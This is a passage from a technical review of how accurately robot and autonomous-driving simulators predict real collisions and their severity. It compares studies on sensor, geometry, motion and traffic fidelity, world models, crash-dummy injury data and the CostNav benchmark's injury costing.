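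Each network in these comparisons came in two versions, one trained on simulated images for the replica and one on real images for the physical car, so some disagreements may reflect differences between the two versions rather than errors in the simulator.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes a later experiment, also with a Donkey Car, that added obstacles and ran the same two programs in simulation and on the physical car. One program found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The other was a single neural network that had learned to steer from real camera images. A crash or a departure from the lane counted as a failure.

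| Program | Course | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor and planner | Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor and planner | Obstacles on or just after bends | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor and planner | A different room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Neural network | Obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network | Obstacles on or just after bends | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
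| Neural network | A different room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

None of the simulated failures matched a real one, although the totals were fairly close, with 5 failures in 29 simulated runs and 7 in 29 real ones. All five simulated failures came in a test that the real car always passed. All seven real failures, including two crashes into obstacles, came in tests that the simulated car always passed. Precision and recall were therefore both zero.

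The planner stopped failing when the researchers gave it the obstacles' exact positions, so its errors seem to have come from how the real car sensed them. The neural network had never trained on simulated images, which probably explains its false alarms. Six combinations of program and course are too few to establish typical error rates, but the experiment shows that a program can fail all five simulated runs without failing on the real car.

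### Two simulators instead of one

Running a test in a second simulator is much cheaper than running it on a car, and it can give a different result from the first. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested one lane-keeping program in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG, so a developer who used only Udacity would have recorded a pass.

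Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures in one simulator at a time and found that an average of 47% also appeared in the other simulators. The figure rose to 70% when they searched in two simulators at once and favoured tests on which both agreed. They call failures that also appear in other simulators "valid", but they didn't try any of them on a physical car.

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, combined the Udacity and BeamNG simulators to predict failures in a simulated replica of the Donkey Car. They grouped similar roads and multiplied the two simulators' failure probabilities for each group, so the product is high only if the car often fails in both. In four of six comparisons, this product correlated better with the replica's failures than either simulator's probability did alone. Because the replica is simulated, these comparisons don't show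 how well the product predicts failures of the physical car. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out in their review that the benefits of both projects don't establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical results.

The way a developer combines two verdicts also matters. Suppose both simulators have the rover study's error rates, their errors are independent, and 1% of situations lead to real failures:

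| Rule for raising an alarm | Real failures caught | Alarms that are real | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails the test | 67% | 7% | 0.36% |
| Both simulators must fail it | 45% | 37% | 0.55% |
| Either simulator may fail it | 89% | 5% | 0.13% |

Counting a test as a failure only when both simulators fail, which is close to what Biagiola and colleagues did, gives engineers fewer false alarms to investigate. It also produces more false passes, so a pass is less reliable than it would be with a single simulator. When safety is the main concern, it is better to investigate a failure in either simulator.

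Two simulators can share an error, just as variants of one simulator can, so independent errors are the best case. If the two simulators' errors always coincide, every row of the table matches the first, and the second simulator adds no information.

### Checking alarms and passes

These studies support using simulation to find failures more than to rule them out. This is partly because a simulated failure doesn't have to predict a real one very often to be useful. In the example with real failures in 1% of situations, a team that repeated simulated failures on the robot would find a real one about every 14 tests, compared with every 100 if it chose situations at random. At GoMentum, where eight people needed half a day to set up the track, five of the eight runs of the two tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe.

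Ruling out failures is harder. In the same example, a third of all the runs that fail on the physical machine pass in simulation, and nobody has a particular reason to recheck them. A developer who wants to rely on passes therefore needs to repeat some of them on the physical machine, not only the simulated failures.

Stocco and colleagues tested one way of choosing which simulated passes to repeat on the real car. During the simulated laps, they ran the steering network many times on each image, switching off a different random part of it each time. They took wide variation in the steering commands as a sign that the network was uncertain. Of the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, 21 failed on the real car, compared with 4 of the other 44.

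Repeating only the uncertain passes on the real car would have found 21 of the 25 false passes with about half the driving. Among the passes with low uncertainty, one in eleven still failed on the real car. Of the measures tried, only uncertainty gave promising results, so the method needs a test on new laps before anyone relies on it.

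## Which kinds of simulator fidelity matter

A simulator can miss a collision because it leaves out a chair leg, gives the robot a flawless depth image, stops the robot too quickly or makes a pedestrian step aside. These errors are in different parts of the simulator, and correcting one does not correct the others. The table separates five parts. Most of the simplifications come from the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues, and the examples are illustrative.

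| Part | Usual simplification | How it can hide a collision | How it can add one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Coarse shapes, tidy layouts | A thin chair leg is missing | A solid block replaces an open table |
| Sensors | Clean images, simple random noise | The real camera misses a glass door | A flaw in the image makes the robot swerve |
| Motion | Motors respond at once | The real robot takes longer to stop | The simulated robot is less stable than the real one |
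| Contact | Rigid objects, simple friction | A brief touch falls between two checks | A light stool acts like a fixed post |
| People and vehicles | Fixed routes or basic reactions | Everyone makes way for the robot | A car on a fixed route drives into the robot |

### Geometry and scanned rooms

To save time, simulators usually check for collisions between simplified shapes, such as boxes, spheres or convex blocks (shapes without hollows). If a table is modelled as one convex block, the simulator will record a collision when a small robot drives between the table's legs. Simulators also check only at intervals. At ten checks per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres between checks, so it can clip the corner of a cabinet without the simulator detecting it.

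Scans of real rooms introduce errors such as holes in surfaces. When Kadian and colleagues removed 5% of the triangles from their scan of the LoCoBot room, the correlation between simulated and real scores fell by 23%. A hole can change both the camera image and where the robot can drive, and the test doesn't show which change lowered the correlation.

Good scans no longer require special equipment. For *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded rooms at a university with an iPhone for 20 to 30 minutes each. Turning each recording into a Gaussian splat took one to two hours of computing time. A splat stores a scene as many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs and can produce realistic images from new viewpoints. They extracted a solid surface from the splat for Habitat and also used the surface from the phone's scanning app for comparison. The robot had to find the place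 shown in a photograph, and an episode succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of that place.

Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.97, but the real tests were small, with ten episodes per policy in one lounge. A policy trained on scans of homes succeeded in 50% of the real episodes, and in 70% after further training in the scanned lounge. For a policy trained on artificial homes, further training raised the success rate from 10% to 40% or 50%, depending on which of the two surfaces was used.

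Individual scores were less reliable than the correlation suggests. Before the extra training, the first policy succeeded in 50% of simulated episodes on the surface extracted from the splat and 76% on the app's surface, although both represented the same lounge. Chhablani and colleagues also trained two policies from scratch in the scanned lounge alone. Both succeeded in almost every simulated episode, but on the real robot one succeeded half the time and the other in one episode out of ten. A replica is therefore a poor test for a policy that has trained in it. None of these scores includes collisions.

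Splats also complicate collision counting because their blobs have no solid surface to hit. *Towards Physically Executable 3D Gaussian for Embodied Navigation* (2026) embeds separate collision objects in the scene, and *Splat2Act* (2026) uses the splat for images and an extracted surface for collisions. The visual and collision versions of a scene can differ. If a chair leg appears only in the images, the simulator counts no collision when the robot drives through it. *Wanderland* (2026) considers splats built from ordinary video unsuitable for benchmarks because their visual and geometric errors are too large, and adds other sensors to the capture.

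A reconstructed scene can also put the ground at the wrong height. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded car journeys as splats. Simpler methods of estimating the road's height from the splats were off by 0.3 to 1.9 metres. Their method, which uses rendered depth and the recorded path of the car's wheels, reduced the error to about 5 centimetres along the driven route and 15 centimetres elsewhere.

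### Camera images and depth

A simulated depth camera usually reports the exact distance to every surface. Real cameras lose data at the edges of objects, ambient light interferes with them, and their measurements become less certain with distance. Adding random noise equally across the image doesn't reproduce missing data, such as a table edge the camera fails to detect. Even so, Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth images generally transfer better from simulation than colour images, which are harder to render convincingly.

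In *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024) compared a learned policy with a conventional planner. The planner's map came from a lidar, a laser scanner, which measured distances in a single horizontal plane. A stool was too thin at that height to show up, so the robot hit it and dragged it away. In a simulator that gave the planner the stool's full outline, the robot would probably have driven around it.

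The planner reached its goal in 80% of 20 real office episodes, compared with 55% for the learned policy, but Bono and colleagues say the planner collided much more often. Although they don't give a count, their description shows that the less safe system had the higher success rate.

For self-driving cars, several recent projects replace the simulator's artificial-looking images with ones rendered from splats. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested one driving system on a real route, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with splat-rendered images. The system never completed the route in the ordinary simulator but always did with the rendered images, which also brought its path closer to the real one. The comparison included failures, which could be crashes or departures from the road, but it covered only one scenario, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

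Small differences in rendering can matter too. In *RECAST* (2026), the same driving program had different collision outcomes when only the rendering of the other vehicles changed. A collision caused by poor rendering is easy to mistake for a driving error.

Li and colleagues try to identify which simulated collisions happened while the images were reliable enough to trust. Splat images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route, so they repair the images with a neural network and check how well the driving program still detects objects. They mark a moment in the simulation as trusted if the car is within 2 or 3 metres of the recorded route, depending on the program, and within 10 degrees of its heading. Of the collisions that were the tested car's fault, 64% happened at trusted moments.

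"Trusted" is a weaker label than it sounds because it is based on comparing detection away from the route with detection in rendered images on the route, not in real photographs. UniAD, one of the four driving programs tested, had a detection score of 0.380 on real images but 0.265 on rendered images on the route. Its driving score also halved when it started 3 metres off the route, although its detection had hardly changed, so some other flaw in the images or the situation must have affected its driving.

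### Simple motion, better navigation

The experiment in *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) is the main challenge to the common assumption among developers that a simulator with more realistic physics will produce better real robots. The researchers trained navigation policies for three four-legged robots, Unitree's A1 and Aliengo and Boston Dynamics' Spot, in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. Each policy set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds once a second.

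The robot's movement was simulated in two ways. In "kinematic" simulation, the program calculated where the chosen speed would take the robot and placed it there, or left it where it was if the move would cause a collision. In "dynamic" simulation, a leg controller turned the chosen speed into forces at the joints, and a physics engine calculated the robot's motion 240 times a second.

Policies trained with simple motion (kinematic) navigated better than those trained with full physics (dynamic), even when the test used dynamic simulation. For the A1 robot in iGibson, the success rate was 62.1% for the kinematic policy and 24.2% for the dynamic one. The dynamic policies were at a disadvantage in these tests because Truong and colleagues trained them with one leg controller and tested them with another. With the original controller, the kinematic policies still did better in all but one comparison.

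Spot then drove five routes, averaging 10 metres, through a real office lobby. Each row of the table covers 15 episodes:

| Training | Real success | Commands per episode | Close approaches per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, dynamic | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, dynamic | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, kinematic | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| iGibson, kinematic | 100% | 33.1 | 4.5 |
| Habitat, kinematic, with motion noise measured one direction at a time | 100% | 27.1 | 2.5 |
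| Habitat, kinematic, with motion noise measured in all directions together | 100% | 22.7 | 2.8 |

The last column, which the paper labels "collisions", counts how often the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. Spot's built-in avoidance system stayed on to protect the robot and intervened at 10 centimetres. The column therefore measures clearance, and we can't know how many close approaches would have become collisions without that system.

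Part of the difference also comes from episode length, because the dynamic policies often got stuck near obstacles and kept issuing commands there. The iGibson dynamic policy made 0.17 close approaches per command, not far above the 0.12 and 0.14 of the two kinematic policies trained without noise. Only the Habitat dynamic policy had a much higher rate, at 0.38.

One of the two explanations Truong and colleagues offer is that kinematic simulation is much faster. The A1 policy trained kinematically for about 500 million steps in three days, while its dynamic counterpart trained for about 50 million in seven. Even in dynamic tests, the kinematic policy's success rate was 12 percentage points higher.

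The other explanation is that the dynamic policies had adapted to incorrect physics. An A1 policy trained in Habitat's dynamic simulation succeeded in 49.8% of episodes there but only 22.3% in iGibson's, although both programs use the same physics engine. On the real Spot, the dynamic policies drove slowly. Truong and colleagues think this is because the simulated robot, unlike the real one, was unstable at high speeds.

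Simple simulated motion can be enough for Spot because the robot comes with a good leg controller, so the policy only has to choose a direction and speed. A policy that had to learn to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, would need detailed physics.

### Fidelity for training and for testing

These results are about training, and a simulator that trains good policies may not give accurate collision rates for them. Low fidelity can help training by making it faster, but speed matters less when testing a finished policy, which takes far fewer steps. Simulator errors that a policy learns to ignore during training may still distort its collision count.

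To find out which kind of simulation is the better test, researchers would have to run the same policies in both and on the robot. Truong and colleagues report only one simulated score per policy for the lobby. Their results are still a reason for caution about detailed physics. The Habitat dynamic policy succeeded in 60% of simulated episodes and 40% of real ones, while the iGibson dynamic policy succeeded in 20% of simulated episodes and 67% of real ones. Each policy had only 15 real episodes, so this reversal in ranking could be partly due to chance.

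Bono and colleagues provide better evidence on testing. Their wheeled robot drives at up to 1 metre per second without stopping between decisions. It makes three decisions a second, and each takes effect a third of a second after the camera image it is based on.

That delay can cause a collision. Suppose the robot is driving at full speed when it sees a cabinet 50 centimetres ahead and commands a stop. In a simulator without delay or inertia, it stops immediately. The real robot travels another 33 centimetres before the command takes effect. If it then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 centimetres more to stop, so it hits the cabinet.

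Bono and colleagues didn't simulate motors, friction and mass separately. They recorded the real robot's response to a series of commands and fitted a simple formula to it. Thirty times a second, the simulator updates the robot's acceleration a and speed v:

a ← a + Δt × [f² × (v* − v) − 2ζf × a]

v ← v + Δt × a

Here v* is the commanded speed and Δt is 1/30 of a second. The constant f sets how quickly the robot responds, and ζ sets how strongly it resists overshooting. Forward motion and turning each have separate values of f and ζ for speeding up and slowing down, making eight constants in all.

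They trained one policy with this motion model and two without it:

| Policy | Success in its own training conditions | Simulated office with measured motion | Real office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps and turns | 92.7% | 35% | 15% |
| Speed commands, instant response | 98.0% | 0% | 20% |
| Speed commands, measured motion | 97.4% | 100% | 40% |

The first column covers 2,500 episodes in scanned homes, and the others cover the same 20 office routes. The three policies look equally good in their own training conditions. In the simulator with measured motion, the policy that did best on the real robot also does best. That simulator also shows the weakness of the second policy, which Bono and colleagues describe as disoriented and constantly crashing.

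Using measured motion did not make the simulator accurate in other respects. It overstated the best policy's success rate by 60 percentage points and ranked the other two policies in the wrong order, although those two differed by only one episode out of 20 in the real runs. The test measured only success, so we can't tell from it whether simulated and real collision counts would have agreed.

This contrast with Truong and colleagues is small, because both teams avoided full physics and both gained from measurements of the real robot. The two kinds of measured motion noise raised Spot's path efficiency (SPL) from 0.83 to 0.88 and 0.89. But for Kadian and colleagues, simulation predicted LoCoBot's scores best with no motion noise. They suspect that their noise model, taken from an earlier benchmark of the robot, didn't match the conditions in their room.

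Systematic effects such as delay and slow braking plausibly matter more than random variation, especially for a fast robot that decides while moving. The three studies can't confirm this because they used different robots in different buildings. Delays and filters inside commercial robots are hard to identify from specifications because manufacturers often restrict access to the lowest level of control. Recording the robot's response, as Bono and colleagues did, avoids that problem.

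Navigation studies have given less attention to contact. Geometry, sensing and motion largely determine whether a robot touches an obstacle, while the contact model determines what happens next. The stool in the office slid away from the robot, but in a scanned room where all furniture is part of one fixed surface, the robot would have stopped or slid along the stool. Bono and colleagues saw another effect of this difference when something briefly blocked their real robot in a doorway. The robot tended to give up on the route, probably because such blockages were rare in simulation, and they had to erase the policy's memory every ten seconds to make it try again.

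### Vehicles that follow a recording

The way a simulator models other road users can change the collision count more than any physical detail. Many driving simulators use log replay, in which every other vehicle repeats the movements it made when a real car recorded the scene. If the tested car drives more slowly than the recording car did, the vehicle behind drives into it without braking.

Li and colleagues measured the effect with four driving programs. They ran 656 episodes with log replay and repeated them with reactive traffic, in which vehicles follow their recorded routes but brake for obstacles. They blamed the tested car for a collision unless it was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table gives the number of episodes with each kind of collision:

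| Driving program | Own fault, replay | Own fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removed almost all the collisions that weren't the tested car's fault. Under replay, 98% of these were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but this could be due to chance.

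The overall driving scores ranked the programs in the same order under replayed and reactive traffic, but the collision counts did not. If we add the two kinds of collision together, VAD has the lowest total under replay and the highest under reactive traffic. Its low total under replay came from being hit less often, which may have little to do with careful driving.

To compare this effect with others, Li and colleagues changed one part of the simulator at a time and checked how often an episode switched between collision and no collision:

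| Change | UniAD | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None, simply repeated | 5% | 6% |
| A few simple vehicles instead of the full traffic | 52% | 45% |
| No repair of camera images | 10% | 15% |
| Coarse road surface | 3% | 2% |
| No suspension | 3% | 0% |
| Standard camera positions instead of measured ones | 3% | 0% |

For these programs, traffic mattered most, followed by images, while the details of the road and suspension made no visible difference. The traffic change altered both the number of vehicles and their behaviour, so its measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of behaviour alone. All of these comparisons are between simulated results, so they show which parts of the simulator affect the count, but not which version is closest to reality. Li and colleagues state that they haven't tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

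### Simulated pedestrians

People are harder to simulate than cars because they don't keep to lanes, they change their minds, and they react to the robot differently depending on the situation. Simulated people typically have fixed routes and a few basic reactions.

A collision count will be too low if the simulated people always avoid the robot, and too high if they never do. Suppose a lobby robot crosses someone's path in 30 out of 100 trips and never gives way. It has no collisions if the simulated people always step aside, and 30 if they follow a script and ignore it. If real people step aside nine times out of ten, the true figure is three. A robot that always gives way would also have no collisions in the first simulator, so the two robots would get the same score. Recording how often people had to stop or change course would reveal the difference.

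Training with overly polite simulated people can make the problem worse, because a policy can learn that people will step aside if it goes straight ahead at walking pace. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can exploit wrong assumptions about human behaviour.

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of simulated pedestrian near a car. The first follows a script and sets off at a fixed time or when the car reaches a fixed distance. The second follows the "social force" model, in which goals attract people and obstacles push them away. The third adds a rule to that model under which people and vehicles share the work of avoiding each other. The fourth, their own, waits at the kerb and decides when to cross.

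| Pedestrian | Collided with the car | Reacted to a change in its driving | Crossed earlier when it gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Social force | 22.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Social force with shared avoidance | 10% | 45% | 17% |
| Li and colleagues' model | 0.8% | 100% | 92% |

The share of tests with a collision ranged from zero to more than a fifth, depending on the pedestrian model. The scripted pedestrian had no collisions, but it set off even when the car was on a parallel road and posed no danger, so it got a perfect "reaction" score because its trigger responds to any car.

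In Li and colleagues' model, the chance that a waiting pedestrian steps into the road within a short time Δt is

P = 1 − exp(−λ × Δt)

The rate λ at which a pedestrian steps out depends on the gap in traffic, whether the car is giving way, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a marked crossing, the distance to the kerb and the pedestrian's walking speed. If λ is 0.2 per second, the chance of stepping out in the next second is about 18%. If the car slows down and λ rises to 1 per second, the chance is about 63%. The pedestrian sees only the car's current movement, after a reaction delay, and can't know what it will do next.

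Li and colleagues fitted most of this formula to real pedestrians in recorded drives, and it predicted other recorded crossings considerably better than a constant rate did. But the recordings contained few cases of cars giving way, so they chose the strength of that effect themselves. The 92% in the table comes mostly from that choice. Their pedestrians may well be more realistic than scripted ones, but they had the least data on the reaction that matters most for a collision count.

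*Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds realistic moving human figures, made from Gaussian splats, to the Habitat simulator, which should help a robot's camera recognise real people. But looking realistic does not ensure that the figures respond to an approaching robot as real people would.

A robot can sometimes avoid people even if its training simulation contained none. Bono and colleagues saw their policy stop for people in the office and drive around them, which they attribute to the heavy penalty for collisions during training. This is encouraging, but they don't report how often the policy succeeded, so it doesn't establish a collision rate around people.

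### World models that generate the test

The newest kind of test environment, the world model, replaces hand-built physics with a neural network trained largely on video. The network predicts what a robot's cameras will show next if the robot carries out a given command. The policy responds to the predicted images with another command, the network predicts the result, and the cycle repeats.

A pure world model doesn't track solid objects, so it has no built-in collisions to count, and a person or another program has to judge from the video what happened. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used a model that interprets images and text as the judge. Their world model preserved the relative ranking of policies and reproduced robot arm movements well, but it had trouble simulating realistic interaction between the robot and objects, which would matter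 a great deal for a collision count.

Driving simulators can avoid the problem by using the world model only for images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) generates the camera views for AlpaSim, a driving simulator that separately tracks every vehicle's position. AlpaSim can then detect collisions from those positions, regardless of what the generated video shows.

However, the arrangement introduces a delay. OmniDreams produces video in blocks of 8 or 16 frames, and neither the tested car nor the traffic can change its plans within a block. At 30 frames per second, 16 frames last about half a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 7 metres. A driving program that could otherwise have braked in that time can't do so in the simulator.

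The paper reports that in 574 reconstructed scenes run in AlpaSim, one driving policy collided in 4.2% of scenes and another in 6.9%. About three quarters of the collisions were at the rear, so they probably depend heavily on the behavior of the vehicles behind. The paper also compares policies in both the reconstructed and the generated scenes, which checks one simulator against another but doesn't check either against collisions on a road.

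Researchers have tested world models against physical robots more in object handling than in navigation, and the correlations can be very high. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its scores for eight policies with a leaderboard of real results and found a correlation of 0.989. The remaining errors tend to make policies look better than they are. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its world model than on real robots, and in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) both world models tested made the tasks easier.

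Technical settings can also change how a simulator ranks policies. World models build each image in several rounds of refinement, and fewer rounds make them faster. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models with only two rounds ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA ranked higher on the real robot. Two models trained differently kept the correct order.

These comparisons with real robots all measure success or progress at a task. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model used for testing should preserve the policies' ranking, success and "risk profile", but its main measure is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. A world model could score well on that measure even if its simulated robots pass through table legs that would stop or break a real robot.

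## From collision counts to physical harm

Even if a simulator predicted the number of real collisions exactly, that number would not measure how much harm they did. A robot that brushes against five cardboard boxes has the same collision count as one that drives into five people's shins. The severity of a collision depends on the robot's speed and mass, on what it hits and, if it hits a person, on which part of the body.

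### Energy, impulse and change in velocity

A moving robot carries kinetic energy,

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres per second. A 50 kg robot carries 25 joules at 1 metre per second and 100 joules at 2. If a new policy drives twice as fast and collides exactly as often as the old one, each collision can release up to four times as much energy.

Crash engineers also use impulse, which is the force of a contact added up over the time it lasts:

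impulse = ∫F dt = m × Δv

Here Δv is the change in velocity that the contact causes. A 50 kg robot that hits a wall at 1 metre per second and stops has a Δv of 1 metre per second and receives an impulse of 50 newton-seconds (N·s). If it bounces back at the same speed, both figures double. The second half of the equation holds only if no other large force acts on the robot. For example, a robot whose wheels keep pressing it against the wall continues to receive impulse from the wall while its velocity stays the same.

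When a robot hits a person, the robot's Δv can be very different from the person's. Suppose the robot rolls into someone at 1.5 metres per second and the two move on together for a moment. If the person is an 80 kg adult, the robot slows by 0.92 metres per second and the adult speeds up by 0.58. With a 15 kg child, the robot slows by only 0.35 and the child speeds up by 1.15. The robot's sensors would record the collision with the child as the milder one, although the child's velocity changes twice as much as the adult's.

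Doctors and crash investigators grade the resulting injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), mainly by their threat to life. Level 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe, 5 critical and 6 almost always fatal. Predicting an AIS level from Δv requires data on what similar collisions did to human bodies.

### Crash tests with dummies

Such data are scarce for small robots. The most relevant come from tests published in 2022. Researchers at a car-crash testing centre in Biel, Switzerland, used a rail system to drive a mobility robot into child and adult dummies. The robot weighed 60 kg, similar to some delivery robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. The child dummy weighed 15 kg and was just over a metre tall, like a child of three to five. The adult dummy represented a man of average size.

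| Impact | Robot mass | Injury measured | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head | 133 kg | Serious or worse | Very low risk | Very low risk | 14% |
| Child's chest | 60 kg | Serious or worse | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32% |
| Child's chest | 133 kg | Serious or worse | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% |
| Adult's lower leg | 133 kg | Moderate (broken shin) | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

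The risk to the head comes from the head injury criterion,

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a dt ]^2.5 }

where a is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. "Max" picks the stretch of time, up to 15 milliseconds long, that gives the highest value. Because of the power of 2.5, a short violent jolt counts for far more than a long gentle push. The child dummy's score was 10 at 1.0 metre per second and 549 at 3.1, so roughly three times the speed produced 55 times the score.

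The speeds in the table are closing speeds, so a slow robot can still be in a fast collision. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot coming the other way at 1.5 collides with it at 3.1 metres per second. A simulator that records only the robot's speed at contact would put this collision in the middle column instead of the last.

Falls were dangerous at every speed. In 7 of the 14 child tests, and in one of the three in which the adult dummy fell, hitting the concrete floor would more likely than not have caused a serious head injury. Even a low-speed collision can therefore cause a serious injury if it knocks someone over. How often this would happen to real people is unclear, because a dummy can't step back or put out a hand. In a lawsuit covered in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a parking attendant alleges that a Starship delivery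 robot knocked her to the ground in 2023.

The tests consisted of only 19 impacts, with two sizes of dummy. The child's injury probabilities are scaled from adult data, and the researchers' computer model of head impacts gave a less reassuring result than the dummy did, with a 5% risk of skull fracture in children at a closing speed of 1.4 metres per second. The tests are good evidence that speed and body part can make a harmless contact dangerous, but they don't establish a speed at which a robot is safe around children.

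### Putting a price on a simulated collision

In *CostNav*, a benchmark they have since revised, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) converted simulated contacts into expected injuries and then into money. They simulated the Segway E1, a 50 kg commercial delivery robot, carrying popcorn through a network of pavements with pedestrians. Seven navigation systems each drove 100 episodes in Isaac Sim, an Nvidia simulator with a physics engine.

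For each contact with a pedestrian, the program takes the Δv and looks up the probability of each injury level in statistics from the US road-safety agency. It then multiplies each probability by the agency's estimate of what such an injury costs society:

injury cost = K × Σ P(level | Δv) × price of level

The prices are $380 for an unhurt person, $8,487 for a minor injury, $60,464 for a moderate one and $261,200 for a serious one. The factor K is the robot's mass divided by that of a passenger vehicle, 50/4,536, or about 0.011. If a contact has a 90% chance of causing no injury, a 9% chance of a minor one and a 1% chance of a moderate one, the average price weighted by those chances is about $1,710, and multiplying by K gives about $19. The program adds up these amounts over the whole run.

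Putting a dollar cost on injuries shows differences between systems that a simple collision count would not. For three of the seven systems, 20% to 22% of runs had a collision after which a person had to come out and recover the robot, but their injury costs were $9.76, $14.38 and $20.58 per run. The two measures cover different contacts, since hitting a bollard can also make a recovery necessary, but similar rates of bad collisions still went with different amounts of expected harm.

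Injury was the largest running cost for six of the seven systems, at $9.30 to $29.89 per run, while a delivery earned $3.49. All seven lost money. NavDP, a learned policy that hardly moved and ran out of time in 91% of its episodes, lost the least. Its injury cost was still $9.30, possibly because simulated pedestrians walked into it.

### Car crashes as a guide to robot collisions

The injury probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation. They come from crashes in which at least one car needed towing, and they describe the occupants of fairly new cars. A pedestrian hit by a robot has no seat belt, airbag or crumple zone. The mean simulated Δv for CANVAS, the system with the most successful deliveries, was also only 0.41 metres per second, or about 1.5 kilometres per hour, far below the level at which a car normally needs towing.

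Multiplying by K doesn't correct this problem. A broken shin costs the same to treat whatever caused it, so K makes sense only if it reduces the chance of injury, to about a ninetieth of the car figure. The formula also uses 4,536 kg, which is the upper weight limit for a passenger vehicle in the statistics, not the weight of a typical car. In the Swiss crash tests, cutting the robot's mass by more than half lowered the risk to the child's chest from 51% to 32%, a proportionally smaller drop. In a head-impact model from the same research, mass made little difference above 20 kg.

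In the Swiss dummy tests, a collision at 1 metre per second carried a 7.7% chance of a moderate leg injury. At $60,464 per injury, the expected cost is about $4,700 per collision. CostNav's mass factor would reduce that to about $51. The $4,700 figure is probably too high for a Segway, because the machine tested was heavier and had a stiff nylon front, but even this rough comparison suggests that scaling by mass can considerably understate the harm of a collision. The total for a run could still be too high, because Kim and colleagues haven't calibrated the number of simulated contacts with pedestrians against real deliveries.

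They acknowledge that the injury term is an approximation and correctly point out that all seven systems would lose money even without it. But the comparison between systems depends much more on that term. CANVAS, which steers by camera and GPS, loses $15.67 less per run than a conventional planner that uses a laser scanner and a prebuilt map. Without the injury term, the difference shrinks to $0.73.

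### A check on a real Segway

Kim and colleagues also ran the simulation-trained CANVAS policy on a real E1, over eight delivery routes on a city pavement:

| Measure | Simulation, 100 runs | Real robot, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered on time and intact | 70% | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Delivered with spoiled food | 10% | 1 of 8 |
| Needed physical help | 20% | 2 of 8 |
| Mean Δv in collisions | 0.41 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
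| Mean impulse in collisions | 149 N·s | 67 N·s |
| Pedestrian injury cost per run | $14.38 | $0 |

They conclude from the similar delivery rates that the simulated physics is adequate and the benchmark can stand in for real deployment. Five successes out of eight are weak evidence for this, because the 95% interval runs from roughly 31% to 86%, and the robot's true delivery rate could be less than half the simulated one. Delivery rate is also a poor test of collision physics, because a robot that gets stuck on a fence fails whether it hit the fence gently or hard.

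The real collisions were more than three times as violent as the simulated ones by Δv but less than half as violent by impulse, because the two impulse figures don't measure the same thing. The real robot's impulse is 50 kg times Δv, or 67 N·s. The same calculation for the simulation gives about 20 N·s, not 149, so the simulated figure must include something else, perhaps the force of a robot that keeps pushing after contact. When impulse is calculated the same way for both, the real collisions are more violent by that measure too.

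Even the real averages are uncertain. They cover three contacts, two with plants and one with a fence, and only the first plant contact was measured. In the other two runs, a safety operator stopped the robot before the collision was over, so Kim and colleagues estimated the outcome. They gave the second plant contact the same value as the first. For the fence, they assumed that the robot would bounce back at full speed, which gives a Δv of 2 metres per second. If they had assumed that it would stop on impact, the mean would have been 1.0 instead of 1.33. That is still more than twice the simulated value, but one measurement and two assumptions are not enough to establish whether the simulator understates severity, or by how much.

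The rules for counting damage differed too. In simulation, a contact with property counted as damage only if its impulse exceeded 100 N·s, the impulse needed to stop a 50 kg robot moving at 2 metres per second, its top simulated speed. All three real contacts counted as damage, although none exceeded that threshold.

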